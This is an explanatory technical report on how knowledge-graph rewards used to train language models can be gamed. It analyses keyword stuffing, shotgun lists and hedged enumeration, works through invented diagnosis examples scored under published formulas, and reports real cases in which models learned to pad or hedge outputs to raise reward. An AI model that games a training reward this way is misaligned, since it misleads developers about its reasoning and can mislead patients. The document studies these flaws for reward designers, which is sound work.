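# Gaming knowledge-graph rewards by naming entities near the answer

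## What a structural reward is and how it could be gamed

A structural reward is a training score for a language model that a program computes from the names in the model's text. The program looks for entities, such as diseases, drugs, people or films, and checks them against a knowledge graph, a database of facts in which entities are points and the relations between them are links. A response scores well if it names the entities on the path to the correct answer, or entities close to the question in the graph. Since 2025, several research groups have trained models with such rewards for medical diagnosis, neuroscience questions and web search.

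A sound argument will usually name the right entities, but so will many unsound arguments, and so will a bare list. A model that earned the reward by naming entities without reasoning any better would be reward hacking, which means scoring high on the training reward without doing what the designers wanted that reward to measure.

### How a reward changes a model

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. Reinforcement learning adjusts these probabilities. The model answers a training question, a scoring rule gives the answer a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a reasoning model this way, with rewards only for a correct final answer and a correct format, and without telling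 the model how to reason. The reward is the algorithm's only information about quality, so two responses to a question that earn the same reward are reinforced equally, even if a reader would think one is better.

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls the workhorse for improving models' reasoning. GRPO works by comparison. The model writes a group of responses to one question (64 of them in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*), and each gets a reward *r*. The algorithm then turns each reward into an advantage *A*:

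*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean(*r₁*, …, *rₙ*)) / std(*r₁*, …, *rₙ*)

A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. *COPO* (2025) explains that training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable. In the basic version, every token of a response gets the same advantage, so a disease name mentioned in passing is reinforced as much as the sentence that settled the diagnosis.

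A small example shows why this matters for partial credit. Suppose a group has four responses, one correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct response gets an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58. If all four are wrong, all four rewards are 0, so the advantages vanish and learning stalls on that question, as *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) describes.

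If the scoring rule gives 0.1 to one of the four wrong responses for naming some relevant entities, that response gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as the correct one got before. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the reward and leaves only the ranking and relative spacing. In a group that also contains a correct answer worth 1, the same 0.1 leaves the wrong response well below average, at about −0.42, and training makes it less probable. Small rewards for wrong answers therefore mainly affect training on questions that the model cannot yet solve.

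Small groups make the effect stronger. In *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, Kansal and Jha (2026) trained a medical model with groups of only two responses to save memory. With two responses, any difference in reward produces equal and opposite advantages of a fixed size. All of this follows from the formula and doesn't yet show what a trained model does. GRPO also caps the size of each update, and many versions penalize drift away from a reference copy of the model. These limits can slow the learning of a bad habit, but they don't change which response in the group got the higher reward.

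### Triples, paths, recall and precision

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples: first entity, relation, second entity. *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (Stephen and Jha, 2026) gives an example with three triples: the substantia nigra (a region of the midbrain) produces dopamine, dopamine inhibits the striatum, and the striatum regulates the motor cortex. Each triple begins where the previous one ended, so they form a path of three "hops" from the substantia nigra to the motor cortex. Stephen and Jha extracted their graph of 9,187 entities and 19,755 triples from a single textbook.

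Paths like this are useful for making exam questions. Kansal and Jha start from a medical graph based on the Unified Medical Language System, a large standard vocabulary of diseases, drugs and symptoms. A program follows links through the graph, and a language model turns the resulting path into a multiple-choice question about a patient. The researchers made 24,660 training questions this way, each with its ground-truth path, the chain of triples that the question was built from and that leads to its answer. This path records the intermediate steps, so they didn't need to ask a doctor to write them down.

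Recall and precision are two standard measures of how well a set of names matches a set of correct items. Recall is the share of the correct items that the response named. Precision is the share of the named items that are correct. If there are three correct items and a response names six items, including all three, its recall is 100% and its precision is 50%. Coverage, the share of the entities on the ground-truth path that a response mentions, is a form of recall. Adding names to a response can raise its recall but never lower it, so a reward based on coverage penalizes a longer list only if it also accounts for precision or length.

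### Why developers want such rewards

The first attraction of a knowledge-graph reward is its low cost. To reward good intermediate steps, developers would usually need people to mark those steps in thousands of responses, which Stephen and Jha call prohibitively expensive. In *RLKGF*, which covers training models to diagnose patients from their described symptoms, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2025) add that human annotators apply inconsistent standards and bring in their own biases. A second neural network can be trained to do the marking, but DeepSeek decided against this for its reasoning tasks because it found that such networks are prone to reward hacking in large training runs. A knowledge graph needs no annotators and no second network. The project page for *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* describes the whole check as "we just compare tokens".

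The other attraction of a structural reward is partial credit. In *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) studied search agents, models that look things up on the web over many steps. One example question asks who directed the 1997 film starring the actor who won an Oscar for *The Revenant*. An agent might correctly identify Leonardo DiCaprio and *Titanic* but name the wrong director. A reward based only on the final answer gives this agent zero, the same as an agent that misunderstood the question. Zhao and colleagues instead reward wrong responses in proportion to the relevant entities they mention, which also restores a learning signal in groups where every answer is wrong. By the arithmetic above, even a small reward has its full effect in these groups.

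In *Beyond Trajectory Rewards*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) aim to assign credit to an agent's individual steps. An agent may take dozens of steps, and a single reward at the end doesn't show which searches helped. Trying several continuations from each step would show this, but it would take a lot of computation. They instead reward each step for the new entities it retrieves or cites, and give larger rewards for entities closer to the answer in a graph.

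Some evidence links naming the relevant entities to answering correctly. Zhao and colleagues had an existing agent attempt each question eight times and compared its correct attempts with its failed ones. The correct attempts mentioned more of the relevant entities on 1,939 questions, and the failed attempts mentioned more on 487. Liu and colleagues report a moderate correlation of 0.334 between their step score and a correct final answer.

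The eight-attempt comparison used an agent that had not been trained with a reward for naming entities. It named entities because it had found them. Once training rewards the names themselves, an agent can also learn to produce them without having found them, and naming entities may no longer correlate with accuracy. In the training runs of Zhao and colleagues, entity matches and accuracy still rose together. That is reassuring about those runs, but it does not rule out easier ways to earn the same reward under another formula or with longer training.

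### From text to score in four steps

The published rewards differ a good deal in detail, but they share a pipeline.

1. A program takes the text to be scored. For Kansal and Jha this is the reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its final answer. Liu and colleagues also count what the agent's searches bring back.
2. The program finds the names in that text and matches each to an entry in the graph, a task known as entity linking. The method can be very simple: Zhao and colleagues count an entity as mentioned if its full name appears, letter for letter, in the agent's thoughts.
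3. It compares the entities with the graph. Kansal and Jha check how many lie on the ground-truth path, while Yan and colleagues use random walks to see how readily the patient's symptoms lead to a given disease.
4. It turns the comparison into a number and combines this with any reward for the final answer. The rules for combining them vary widely. Zhao and colleagues give the entity bonus only to wrong responses, whereas Stephen and Jha give theirs only to right ones, an arrangement called gating.

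Step 2 discards most of what makes a text an argument. A simple linker takes in assertions, denials and conclusions, and outputs only a set of names. For example, "it is pneumonia" and "it is not pneumonia" yield the same entity. This makes hedged enumeration possible, where the response names several candidates in qualified or negative statements without asserting any of them.

Keyword stuffing, which means adding relevant names to a text without using them in any argument, works at step 3. A comparison that checks only whether the path's entities are present cannot detect whether the response connected them as the triples do. A shotgun list, a long list of candidate answers given so that one of them will match, works at step 4 if the score counts matches without penalizing misses.

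The choice of text at step 1 makes all of this easier. In Kansal and Jha's multiple-choice questions, the final answer is a single letter, so a model cannot list four diseases there, but it can list them in the trace before picking a letter.

Trained models have already shown one of these habits under a reward that involved no graph. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a model that names people's emotions in its own words. The metric behind its reward ignored synonyms, so adding them carried no penalty, and each extra word was another chance to match the correct label. The model produced long answers full of emotion words, and the developers responded by penalizing length. For graph-based rewards, Stephen and Jha describe a common failure in which a model writes as much as possible so that words from the path turn up incidentally. They subtract points for excessive length but do not report how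 often the failure occurred.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that every component added to a reward gives the model another way to exploit it. This applies to a structural reward even when the reward for the final answer is kept. How much reward a trick yields depends on the exact formula, so it helps to try the formulas on one fixed case.

### One patient, four responses

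The following case is invented. A patient has cough, fever and nasal congestion, and the question asks for the diagnosis. The true diagnosis is pneumonia. The graph uses a single relation, "causes", running from disease to symptom, as the medical graph of Yan and colleagues does. It contains six triples:

| Disease | Symptoms it causes in the graph |
|---|---|
| Pneumonia | cough, fever |
| Rhinitis (inflammation of the nose) | cough, nasal congestion |
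| Asthma | cough |
| Enteritis (inflammation of the small intestine) | fever |

The ground-truth path has three entities. It runs from cough to pneumonia to fever, following the first link backwards. Nasal congestion is not on the path and is there to make the case harder. It points to rhinitis, which explains two of the three symptoms, as pneumonia does. The graph alone does not show which two matter more. Cough and fever also appear in the question, so a response can name both just by repeating the patient's complaint.

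Here are four responses a model might give. The last column lists what a simple entity linker would extract from the reasoning trace.

| Response | Reasoning trace | Final answer | Entities in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned answer | "One disease should explain the cough and the fever together. Pneumonia causes both." | Pneumonia | pneumonia, cough, fever |
| Keyword-stuffed answer | "Key concepts for this case: pneumonia, cough, fever." | Rhinitis | pneumonia, cough, fever |
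| Shotgun list | "Cough, fever and nasal congestion can come from pneumonia, rhinitis, asthma or enteritis." | Pneumonia, rhinitis, asthma or enteritis | all four diseases and all three symptoms |
| Hedged enumeration | "The cough and nasal congestion suggest rhinitis. Given the fever, pneumonia cannot be excluded." | Probably rhinitis | rhinitis, pneumonia, cough, fever, nasal congestion |

The hedged response is the hardest to fault. A careful doctor might write those two sentences, and mentioning pneumonia is useful to the patient even though the diagnosis is wrong. The stuffed response can't be defended this way, yet after entity linking its trace is identical to that of the reasoned answer. Any reward computed only from the trace's entities must therefore score the two equally, and only the final answer can distinguish them.

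## How entity linking gives credit for hedged and denied mentions

A simple linker extracts the same entity from "pneumonia is unlikely" as from "pneumonia", because entity linking only identifies what a name refers to. Determining whether the writer believes that thing is present requires another program.

### From a name to an entry in the graph

*Entity Linking Meets Deep Learning* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2021) breaks entity linking into stages. First, a recognition tool marks the mentions, which are stretches of text that might name something. The linker looks up each mention in a dictionary of names and lists the candidate entries. For "MJ", the list includes Michael Jordan, Michael Jackson and the singer Mj Rodriguez. The linker ranks the candidates and picks the best one. A last check can label the mention as unlinkable if the database has no entry for it.

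The evidence that Shen and colleagues list for the ranking stage all concerns which entity a name refers to: how often people use the name for each candidate, how similar the spellings are, whether the type fits, whether the context resembles the entry's description, and whether the entities in the document belong together. The surrounding words therefore help identify the entity, but a denial among them has no effect. In "MJ did not play basketball last night", "basketball" points to Michael Jordan and "not" makes no difference. In "despite the cough and fever, pneumonia is unlikely", the two symptoms strengthen the link to pneumonia.

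### What each method counts as a mention

Structural rewards often use something simpler than a full linker. Kansal and Jha compare the trace with a set of "path tokens" that stand for the entities on the ground-truth path, without finding or ranking candidates. If the tokens are single words, part of a name can match, so "bacterial" in "bacterial meningitis" would match a path that contains bacterial pneumonia. Exact string matching, which Zhao and colleagues use for their search agents, requires the whole name, so it rules out partial matches but misses synonyms and abbreviations.

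Biomedical linkers handle variation better. The open-source tools QuickUMLS and scispaCy match text to the Unified Medical Language System. QuickUMLS searches for text that approximately matches a name in the vocabulary. In scispaCy, a trained recognizer marks the mentions, and the linker compares their three-character sequences with those of names in the vocabulary. If a text says pneumonia is unlikely, both tools still link to the entry for pneumonia, because "unlikely" isn't part of the matched name. A language model can also do the matching, in which case the result depends on its instructions.

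| Method | What it counts as a mention of pneumonia | "Pneumonia is unlikely" |
|---|---|---|
| Token overlap | The word itself, or possibly one word of a longer name | Counts |
| Exact string match | The full name, letter for letter | Counts |
| Biomedical linker | The name, a listed synonym or a close spelling | Counts |
| Language model | Whatever its prompt defines as a mention | Depends on the prompt |

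Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, measured how often such checks go wrong on short answers to trivia questions. Requiring the whole answer to equal a reference answer rejected 82% of the correct answers and accepted 1% of the wrong ones. Checking only whether the response contains a reference answer, which is closest to what an entity reward does, rejected 28% of the correct answers and accepted about 6% of the wrong ones. A language model that compared answers with the references rejected about 20% and accepted about 3%. The 6% comes from systems that nobody had trained against the check, whereas training against it would reinforce whatever the wrongly accepted answers have in common.

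*ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) shows more clearly how badly name matching can fail. It tested question answering over the hospital records of 43 patients and scored most of the answers by keyword. Stinard, an emergency physician, warns that "pneumonia is absent" and "patient has pneumonia" could both match. One of the tested systems used no language model and, instead of answering, replied to nearly every question that it had found no relevant links in the graph. The keyword scorer still marked it right on 99.1% of the questions about negation, because the reply contained the word "No".

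Fifteen other questions asked how a patient's medication had changed between hospital stays. The keyword scorer passed all of the main system's answers, but Stinard, reading them as a physician, rated none fully correct. The scorer found the drug names but didn't check the comparison between the two stays. The reference answers were also flawed, so the matching method doesn't fully explain the disagreement between the scorer and Stinard.

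### Recording negation and doubt

The missing step is assertion detection, which labels each mention, for example as present, absent or possible, before it is counted. The coverage formulas of Kansal and Jha and of Stephen and Jha include no such label.

The classic method is NegEx, a set of rules from 2001. It searches a medical note for trigger phrases such as "no" and "denies", determines how much of the sentence each phrase applies to, and marks the medical terms in that range as negated. A later system, ConText, added rules for past conditions and for conditions that someone other than the patient has, such as a mother's breast cancer. Stinard extended both into a classifier with 122 trigger patterns and seven labels. For example, "ruled out" marks a condition as absent, and "possible" or "consistent with" marks it as uncertain.

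Rules of this kind do well on plain denials. Stinard quotes a precision of 94.5% for NegEx and a recall of 77.8%, so it missed more than a fifth of the negated terms. On 189 mentions that Stinard labelled by hand, the newer classifier had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect) of 0.97 for absent conditions but only 0.67 for possible ones. It found all 15 possible conditions, but half of the mentions it labelled as possible belonged in other categories, usually because a hedging word stood near a condition that was certainly present. In "edema, likely due to noncompliance", for example, "likely" applies only to the cause of the swelling.

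Trained classifiers improve on the rules, but they have the same weak spot. Kocaman, Gul and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Negation Detection*, compared a range of them on a standard set of hospital notes:

| Classifier | F1, absent | F1, possible |
|---|---|---|
| NegEx | 0.897 | no such label |
| Azure AI Text Analytics (Microsoft) | 0.761 | 0.583 |
| Comprehend Medical (Amazon) | 0.788 | 0.659 |
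| GPT-4o, with instructions only | 0.891 | 0.692 |
| BioBERT, a small model trained on biomedical text | 0.972 | 0.787 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned for the task | 0.975 | 0.759 |

The researchers work for John Snow Labs, which sells such tools. They could score the two cloud services only on terms those services had found themselves. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model may do better. Still, every system that covers both labels, including the company's own, does clearly worse on "possible". Hedged enumeration depends on this kind of wording, so a reward that filtered mentions by assertion label would be least reliable on the answers that most need filtering.

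Using these classifiers on reasoning traces raises two further difficulties. First, they use only a small window of text, which for the fine-tuned Llama model is two sentences on either side of the term. A trace can name pneumonia in its first paragraph and abandon it in its last, and a label based on the first paragraph won't reflect that change. Second, classifying mentions with a language model can be slow. Kocaman and colleagues report that a language model took 300 seconds on a graphics processor to do a job that a small classifier did in 3 seconds on an ordinary processor. That difference would matter in a training run that scores 16 or 64 responses to every question.

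Even a perfect filter for hedged and denied mentions would stop only some of the tricks. "Key concepts for this case: pneumonia, cough, fever" contains no trigger phrase, so NegEx would keep all three terms. If the reward counts only confident mentions, a model can drop the hedges and assert every candidate.

### A search model that learned to hedge

The loophole follows from how the programs work, but a model in training may not find it. The closest documented case comes from video search and involves no knowledge graph. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model at TikTok that rewrites a user's search query to take into account the video they watched before typing it.

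Nobody can say what the correct rewrite is, so the team built its reward from the relevance scorer that ranks videos on the live service. The scorer gives any pair of query and video a number from 0 to 1. For each rewrite, the team averages this number over videos that users tended to click (*P*), videos that users tended to ignore (*N*) and five random videos (*R*). The reward is then

base reward = (*P*^1.1 / *N*) × (*P* / *R*)^0.05

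with limits at 0.05 and 20. The second factor has a tiny exponent, so what mostly matters is how far the clicked videos outscore the ignored ones. The model writes 30 rewrites of each query, and training makes the two best more probable relative to the two worst.

During a pilot deployment, the rewrites grew slowly longer each week and many more of them hit the 30-token limit, while the reward measures kept improving. The team found that the model had learned to append hedging clauses that named several things the user might have meant. This worked because the scorer had a mild bias towards shared words, and because clicked videos typically covered more of the possible meanings than ignored ones did. The extra keywords therefore raised *P* slightly and barely changed *N*.

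The length limit hid part of the problem. To match the live service, the system cut each rewrite at 30 tokens before scoring it, so a rewrite that would have run much longer was not penalized for its length. As a result, the reward measures didn't show whether a model was finishing in time or overrunning the limit more and more often.

The team's repair multiplies the reward by two penalties, one for each mechanism:

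reward = base reward × min(25 / *L*, 1)^0.05 × 0.98^*c*

Here *L* is the length in tokens, and *c* is 1 if the limit cut the rewrite off and 0 otherwise. A rewrite that fills all 30 tokens loses about 0.9% for its length and another 2% if the limit cut it off, or 2.9% in total. With *N* and *R* unchanged, that is enough to cancel the gain from a hedge that raises *P* by up to about 2.6%. As in GRPO, training compares responses to the same input, so even small differences in reward can matter.

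To test the repair, Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the model on the same week of data and evaluated both on the following week.

| Measure | Without the penalties | With the penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 27.56 | 22.89 |
| Share of rewrites cut off by the limit | 82% | 38% |
| Relevance to clicked videos (*P*) | 0.374 | 0.394 |
| Relevance to clicked over random videos (*P* / *R*) | 11.38 | 11.83 |
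| Full reward | 1.334 | 1.352 |

The rewrites became 17% shorter, and fewer than half as many hit the limit. The comparison covers only one pair of training runs and includes no count of hedging clauses, so the fall in hedging is inferred from the fall in length. It is also a little odd that *P* rose, since the hedges had supposedly been raising it. Perhaps the long rewrites had passed the point where extra keywords helped, but no experiment tests this.

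The team now replaces the live model with a new weekly version only if three reward measures improve and four measures of the text, including length and the share of outputs cut off, stay within set bounds. Over five months, this rule held back 4 of 20 versions. Three of those versions passed on the reward measures and failed only on the text measures.

Naming several meanings in a search query misleads nobody, because a query makes no claim, but doing the same in a diagnosis can mislead a patient. The model exploited TikTok's scorer even though that scorer is a trained network with only a mild bias towards shared words. The case for concern is stronger with structural rewards, because a graph coverage reward consists almost entirely of matching names.

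### How graders treat several answers at once

Benchmarks for factual questions face the same behaviour in final answers. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, uses a language model to grade each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The grading instructions in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) permit hedging and guessing as long as the response includes the full correct answer. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), which reuses the grader, reports that it also requires the response to contain no incorrect information or contradictions. The correct grade for "either pneumonia or rhinitis" is therefore unclear, because the response includes the right answer but the other half may count as incorrect information.

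For *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) ran the grader ten times on each response, then read the responses on which its verdicts differed most. Hedges and soft refusals recurred among them. The revised grading instructions allow a response to mention several candidates only if it eventually commits to one, and the grade depends on that one. A response that never commits counts as not attempted, so listing guesses brings no benefit.

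Their examples use the names of Barack Obama's daughters. "Malia and Sasha" is correct even when the writer adds that they would have to double-check, while "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" is incorrect. An answer that lists three possible pairs of names without choosing one counts as not attempted. By this rule, the reasoned answer about the patient with pneumonia is correct and the shotgun list is not attempted. The stuffed answer, the hedged enumeration, and a response that withdraws pneumonia in favour of rhinitis are all incorrect, because each settles on rhinitis. Haas and colleagues do not report how accurately the revised grader applies the rule to such responses.

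Other graders use different rules. A shorter SimpleQA prompt in *Cortex* (2026) marks contradictory answers as incorrect and vague ones as not attempted, but has no rule for lists. Questions in *DeepSearchQA* (2026) can have several correct answers. Its grader puts responses that contain all of them plus some wrong ones in a separate category and treats this as a hedging failure.

The grader that Feng and colleagues built first classifies a response as committing to no answer, one answer or several. A response that expresses doubt and then gives an answer counts as one answer. Apart from a small adjustment, a refusal scores 0, a single answer that matches a reference scores 1, and several candidates score 0.25 whether or not any of them is right. This is harmless in evaluation, the grader's intended use. As a training reward, it would favour lists on hard questions, because a model with less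 than roughly a one-in-four chance of being right would score higher on average by naming two candidates than by choosing one.

All these rules apply to the answer a response gives. They would not carry over easily to a reasoning trace, which normally considers several possibilities before settling on one.

### Honest uncertainty

A ban on hedging would also prohibit honest expressions of doubt, since they can use the same words as evasive ones. An honest hedge helps the reader judge how far to trust an answer, while an evasive one lists several names so that one of them will match, without helping the reader choose between them. The difference may be impossible to see in a single response, but over many responses, honest hedges should appear more often where the model is wrong.

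Models hedge more when they are wrong, to some extent. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%. But the signal was weak. The wording separated right from wrong answers with a score of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge. Some of the questions left out a detail needed to answer them. Of the 471 answers that models gave to these anyway, only 27 stated an assumption or pointed out the gap first. Models in ordinary use thus hedge too little, and a reward that penalized every hedge could make this worse.

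Name matching gives credit for a disease the writer has ruled out, but it can give none for an honest hedge that uses other words. On ten of Stinard's questions about conditional statements, Stinard judged 80% of the answers from a model without access to the full records at least partly correct. The keyword scorer accepted none of them, because these cautious answers lacked the expected words.

A coverage reward also gives the same credit to "pneumonia cannot be excluded" whether the phrase is a reasonable inference from the fever or only serves to put the name in the trace. If the model had to attach a probability to each diagnosis, a program could score those probabilities against the correct diagnosis without interpreting the wording.

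## Rewards that count the entities a response mentions

The simplest structural rewards count how many of the right entities a response mentions. Kansal and Jha add this count to the score of every response, whether its final answer is right or wrong. Zhao and colleagues add theirs only to wrong answers and keep it small. Neither reward penalizes naming too many entities, but they differ a lot in how much a model can gain by doing so.

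### What the path reward pays for

Kansal and Jha's reward is the sum of two terms:

total reward = answer term + path term

answer term = 0.1 if the final answer is right, −1 if it is wrong

path term = min(1.2 × coverage + 0.3 × *h*, 1.5) × *φ*

Here *h* is 1 if the reasoning trace contains at least two entities from the ground-truth path, and 0 otherwise. The factor *φ* shrinks the path term when a trace is repetitive. Kansal and Jha included *h* to discourage trivial matches and *φ* to reduce reward hacking. They made the answer term lopsided because a heavy penalty for errors should push the model to try other answers. The cap of 1.5 has no effect, since full coverage plus the bonus comes to exactly 1.5.

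In this example, the question about the invented patient with cough, fever and nasal congestion is multiple-choice, with pneumonia and rhinitis among the options. The path's three entities are cough, pneumonia and fever. Without a repetition penalty (*φ* = 1), the total rewards are as follows.

| Path entities in the trace | Path term | Total if the answer is rhinitis (wrong) | Total if the answer is pneumonia (right) |
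|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −1.0 | 0.1 |
| Cough | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.5 |
| Cough and fever | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Cough, fever and pneumonia | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

A correct diagnosis raises the reward by 1.1, and so does repeating two of the patient's symptoms. A wrong answer that restates the complaint therefore earns 0.1, the same as a correct answer with no relevant entities in its trace. If the model also mentions pneumonia before choosing rhinitis, it earns 0.5. The stuffed answer and the hedged enumeration from the earlier example both earn 0.5, and the reasoned answer earns 1.6.

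The shotgun list scores higher if the model puts it in its trace and then picks the right letter. The total is then 1.6, the same as for the reasoned answer, because the formula has no penalty for the extra mentions of asthma and enteritis.

A model may not need any medical knowledge to produce these names, since the two symptoms appear in the question and pneumonia appears in the options. In both sample traces that Kansal and Jha print, the model goes through the options one by one, so it names the entities even in options it rejects. Kansal and Jha don't report what share of the path entities already appear in the question or the options. The higher that share, the more of the path term a model can earn by copying.

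The two safeguards do little against this kind of stuffing. The symptoms in the question already satisfy the two-match condition, and if the program compares single words, a single two-word name such as "bacterial pneumonia" might too. Coverage counts each name only once, so a model that stuffs its trace has no reason to repeat names and trigger the repetition penalty.

All of this assumes that the program compares names, but Kansal and Jha's descriptions of the check are not quite consistent. In the algorithm listing in their appendix, the program extracts triples from the trace and verifies them against the path. That program would give no reward to "Key concepts for this case: pneumonia, cough, fever", which states no relation. But the formula in the main text compares sets of tokens that stand for entities and leaves out the relations. Their project page repeats the formula and also describes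 the check as a comparison of tokens. The calculations here use the token version because it is better supported.

### Why small gaps count in a group of two

Kansal and Jha's model wrote only two responses to each training question, so the advantages are the same size no matter how small the gap between the two rewards.

Suppose both responses answer rhinitis. One restates cough and fever and earns 0.1, and the other also mentions pneumonia and earns 0.5. The mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation 0.2, so the advantages are −1 and +1. Now compare a fully reasoned correct answer, worth 1.6, with a bare wrong one, worth −1. The mean is again 0.3, the standard deviation is 1.3, and the advantages are again +1 and −1. Training therefore pushes as hard towards mentioning pneumonia in a wrong answer as it does towards a correct diagnosis. (Programs that use the sample formula for the standard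 deviation get ±0.71 in both cases.)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that on hard questions a group of two responses often contains only failures, so an answer-only reward provides no training signal. The path term still provides one, but it trains the model to name more of the entities on the path.

*It Takes Two* (2025) makes a reasonable argument for groups of two. It interprets GRPO as a contrast between better and worse responses and shows that a small group makes the estimate of this contrast noisier but not biased. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports this noise in practice, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained less smoothly with groups of two than with groups of four or eight. This noise averages out over many questions, but a consistent preference for the response that names more entities would not.

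When both responses in a group are right or both are wrong, the answer term is the same for each, so the path term alone determines the ranking. Before reinforcement learning, Kansal and Jha's smaller model answered about 71% of the test questions correctly. If it had the same chance on every training question, two independent responses would be both right or both wrong about 59% of the time (0.71² + 0.29²). The share would be higher if some questions were consistently easy and others consistently hard. When one response is right and the other is wrong, the wrong one ranks first only if its path term is more than 1.1 higher.

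In most groups where the two responses agree, both answers would be right. The reward is then higher for the trace that mentions more path entities, so training makes the terser correct response less probable. This might be good if the longer trace explains the answer better, but the formula would rank the two in the same order if the extra names were only a list.

### What the training runs found

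Kansal and Jha compared several versions of the reward on Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate 19,660 worked answers (supervised fine-tuning), then used reinforcement learning on 5,000 further questions. They tested it on ICD-Bench, which has 3,675 medical questions built from the same kind of graph paths.

| Reward used in reinforcement learning | Accuracy |
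|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 70.86% |
| Path term only | 79.29% |
| Answer only: 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 79.46% |
| Answer only: 0.1 if right, −1 if wrong | 79.54% |
| Path term plus answer: 1 or 0 | 68.03% |
| Path term plus answer: 0.1 or −1 | 82.20% |
| All rewards combined | 55.21% |

Combining the path term with the negative answer term gave the best result, 2.66 percentage points (about 98 test questions) above the best answer-only run. That answer-only run, whose reward did not use the trace, achieved about three quarters of the combination's improvement over the fine-tuned model.

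The path-only reward gave no credit for a correct answer, yet accuracy rose by more than 8 points. The model may be using the entity names it writes to reach the right option, since each token influences the ones that follow. But three quite different rewards produced results within 0.25 points of one another, which suggests that much of the gain could come from something the runs had in common, such as further training of all the model's parameters on medical questions. A run with a random reward would help separate these explanations, but Kansal and Jha don't report one.

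The other two combined results are harder to understand. Replacing the answer term of 0.1 or −1 with one of 1 or 0 reduces the gap between a right and a wrong answer from 1.1 to 1.0. In a group of two, the advantages depend only on how the responses rank, so the swap matters only when a wrong response leads on the path term by between 1.0 and 1.1. In the invented patient example, a wrong answer that restates cough and fever leads a bare correct answer by exactly 1.1 on the path term, so it ties under the negative version and narrowly wins under the other. Such pairs should be uncommon. Without the path term, the two answer rewards should have the same effect, and the answer-only runs differ by just 0.08 points.

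With the path term, however, the same swap lowered accuracy from 82.20% to 68.03%, below that of the fine-tuned model. Kansal and Jha attribute this to instability when ordinary answer rewards are combined with path rewards. If these runs used groups of two and the standard normalization, the formula does not obviously explain such a large effect. The runs may have differed in some other setting, or results may vary a lot from one run to the next. If results do vary that much, a lead of 2.66 points from a single pair of runs is weak evidence that the path term helps.

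A second set of experiments points the same way. Kansal and Jha also applied reinforcement learning directly to the original model, without supervised fine-tuning.

| Training questions | Answer reward only | Answer reward plus path term |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 69.36% | 67.51% |
| 10,000 | 67.56% | 64.24% |
| 24,660 | 70.18% | 68.41% |

Adding the path term to an ordinary answer reward lowered accuracy at every training size, as it did after fine-tuning. The path term helped only when combined with the negative answer term. It isn't clear from these results whether stuffing responses with entities caused the drop in accuracy.

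### The reward that counted "therefore"

Kansal and Jha did see reward hacking with a cruder reward called "thinking quality". Half of its score depended on whether the trace was longer than 20 characters. Another 30% came from counting words such as "first", "then", "therefore" and "finally", and the last 20% came from numbered lists. A repetition penalty applied here too. They report, without giving examples or frequencies, that training with this reward was often unstable and that the model learned to produce reasoning that achieved nothing.

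That could happen because the same few connecting words earn the score on every question. The path term is harder to game this way because the words it counts change with the question, so a model has to work out which names belong, from its own knowledge or from the question's text. The similarity is still worrying because both rewards give credit for words that usually accompany good reasoning, and neither checks how the model uses them.

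The "all rewards" run combined the thinking-quality reward with the path term, the ordinary answer term and a measure of word overlap with a reference trace from a larger model. Its score fell to 55.21%. Kansal and Jha suggest that conflicting training signals or reward hacking caused the drop. No run removes the components one at a time, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of them.

Unlike coverage, the overlap measure penalizes padding. It divides the number of shared words by the number of different words in the two texts together, so every irrelevant word lowers the score. Coverage divides only by the size of the path. Kansal and Jha acknowledge that the overlap measure encourages the model to mention the correct clinical entities without verifying the connections between them. Their path term does too, at least in its token version.

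### Why better accuracy does not show that the names are used

The answer term in this reward could teach a model to choose the right option more often, and the path term could at the same time teach it to scatter names through its traces. Its accuracy would then rise even if the names contributed nothing. Comparing it with a model trained with the same answer term but no path term would test whether the names help.

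For the larger model, Qwen3 14B, Kansal and Jha don't report that comparison. They compare the full method with supervised fine-tuning alone, and accuracy rises from 75.95% to 83.62%. The gain is largest on the longest paths, at 7.5 points for four hops and 11.1 points for five, although the training questions had at most three. Kansal and Jha take this as evidence that the path reward teaches the model to combine facts. The result is good evidence that the model can handle longer questions than it trained on, but reinforcement learning on answers alone produced most of the gain on the smaller model and might have done the same here.

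They also checked whether the model had memorized pieces of its training paths. Accuracy was 82.0% on test questions that shared no triples with any training path and 78.4% on those that shared a chain of three, so memorization is unlikely to explain the results. However, this check covers only the final answers, so a model that names entities without using them to reach its answer would also pass.

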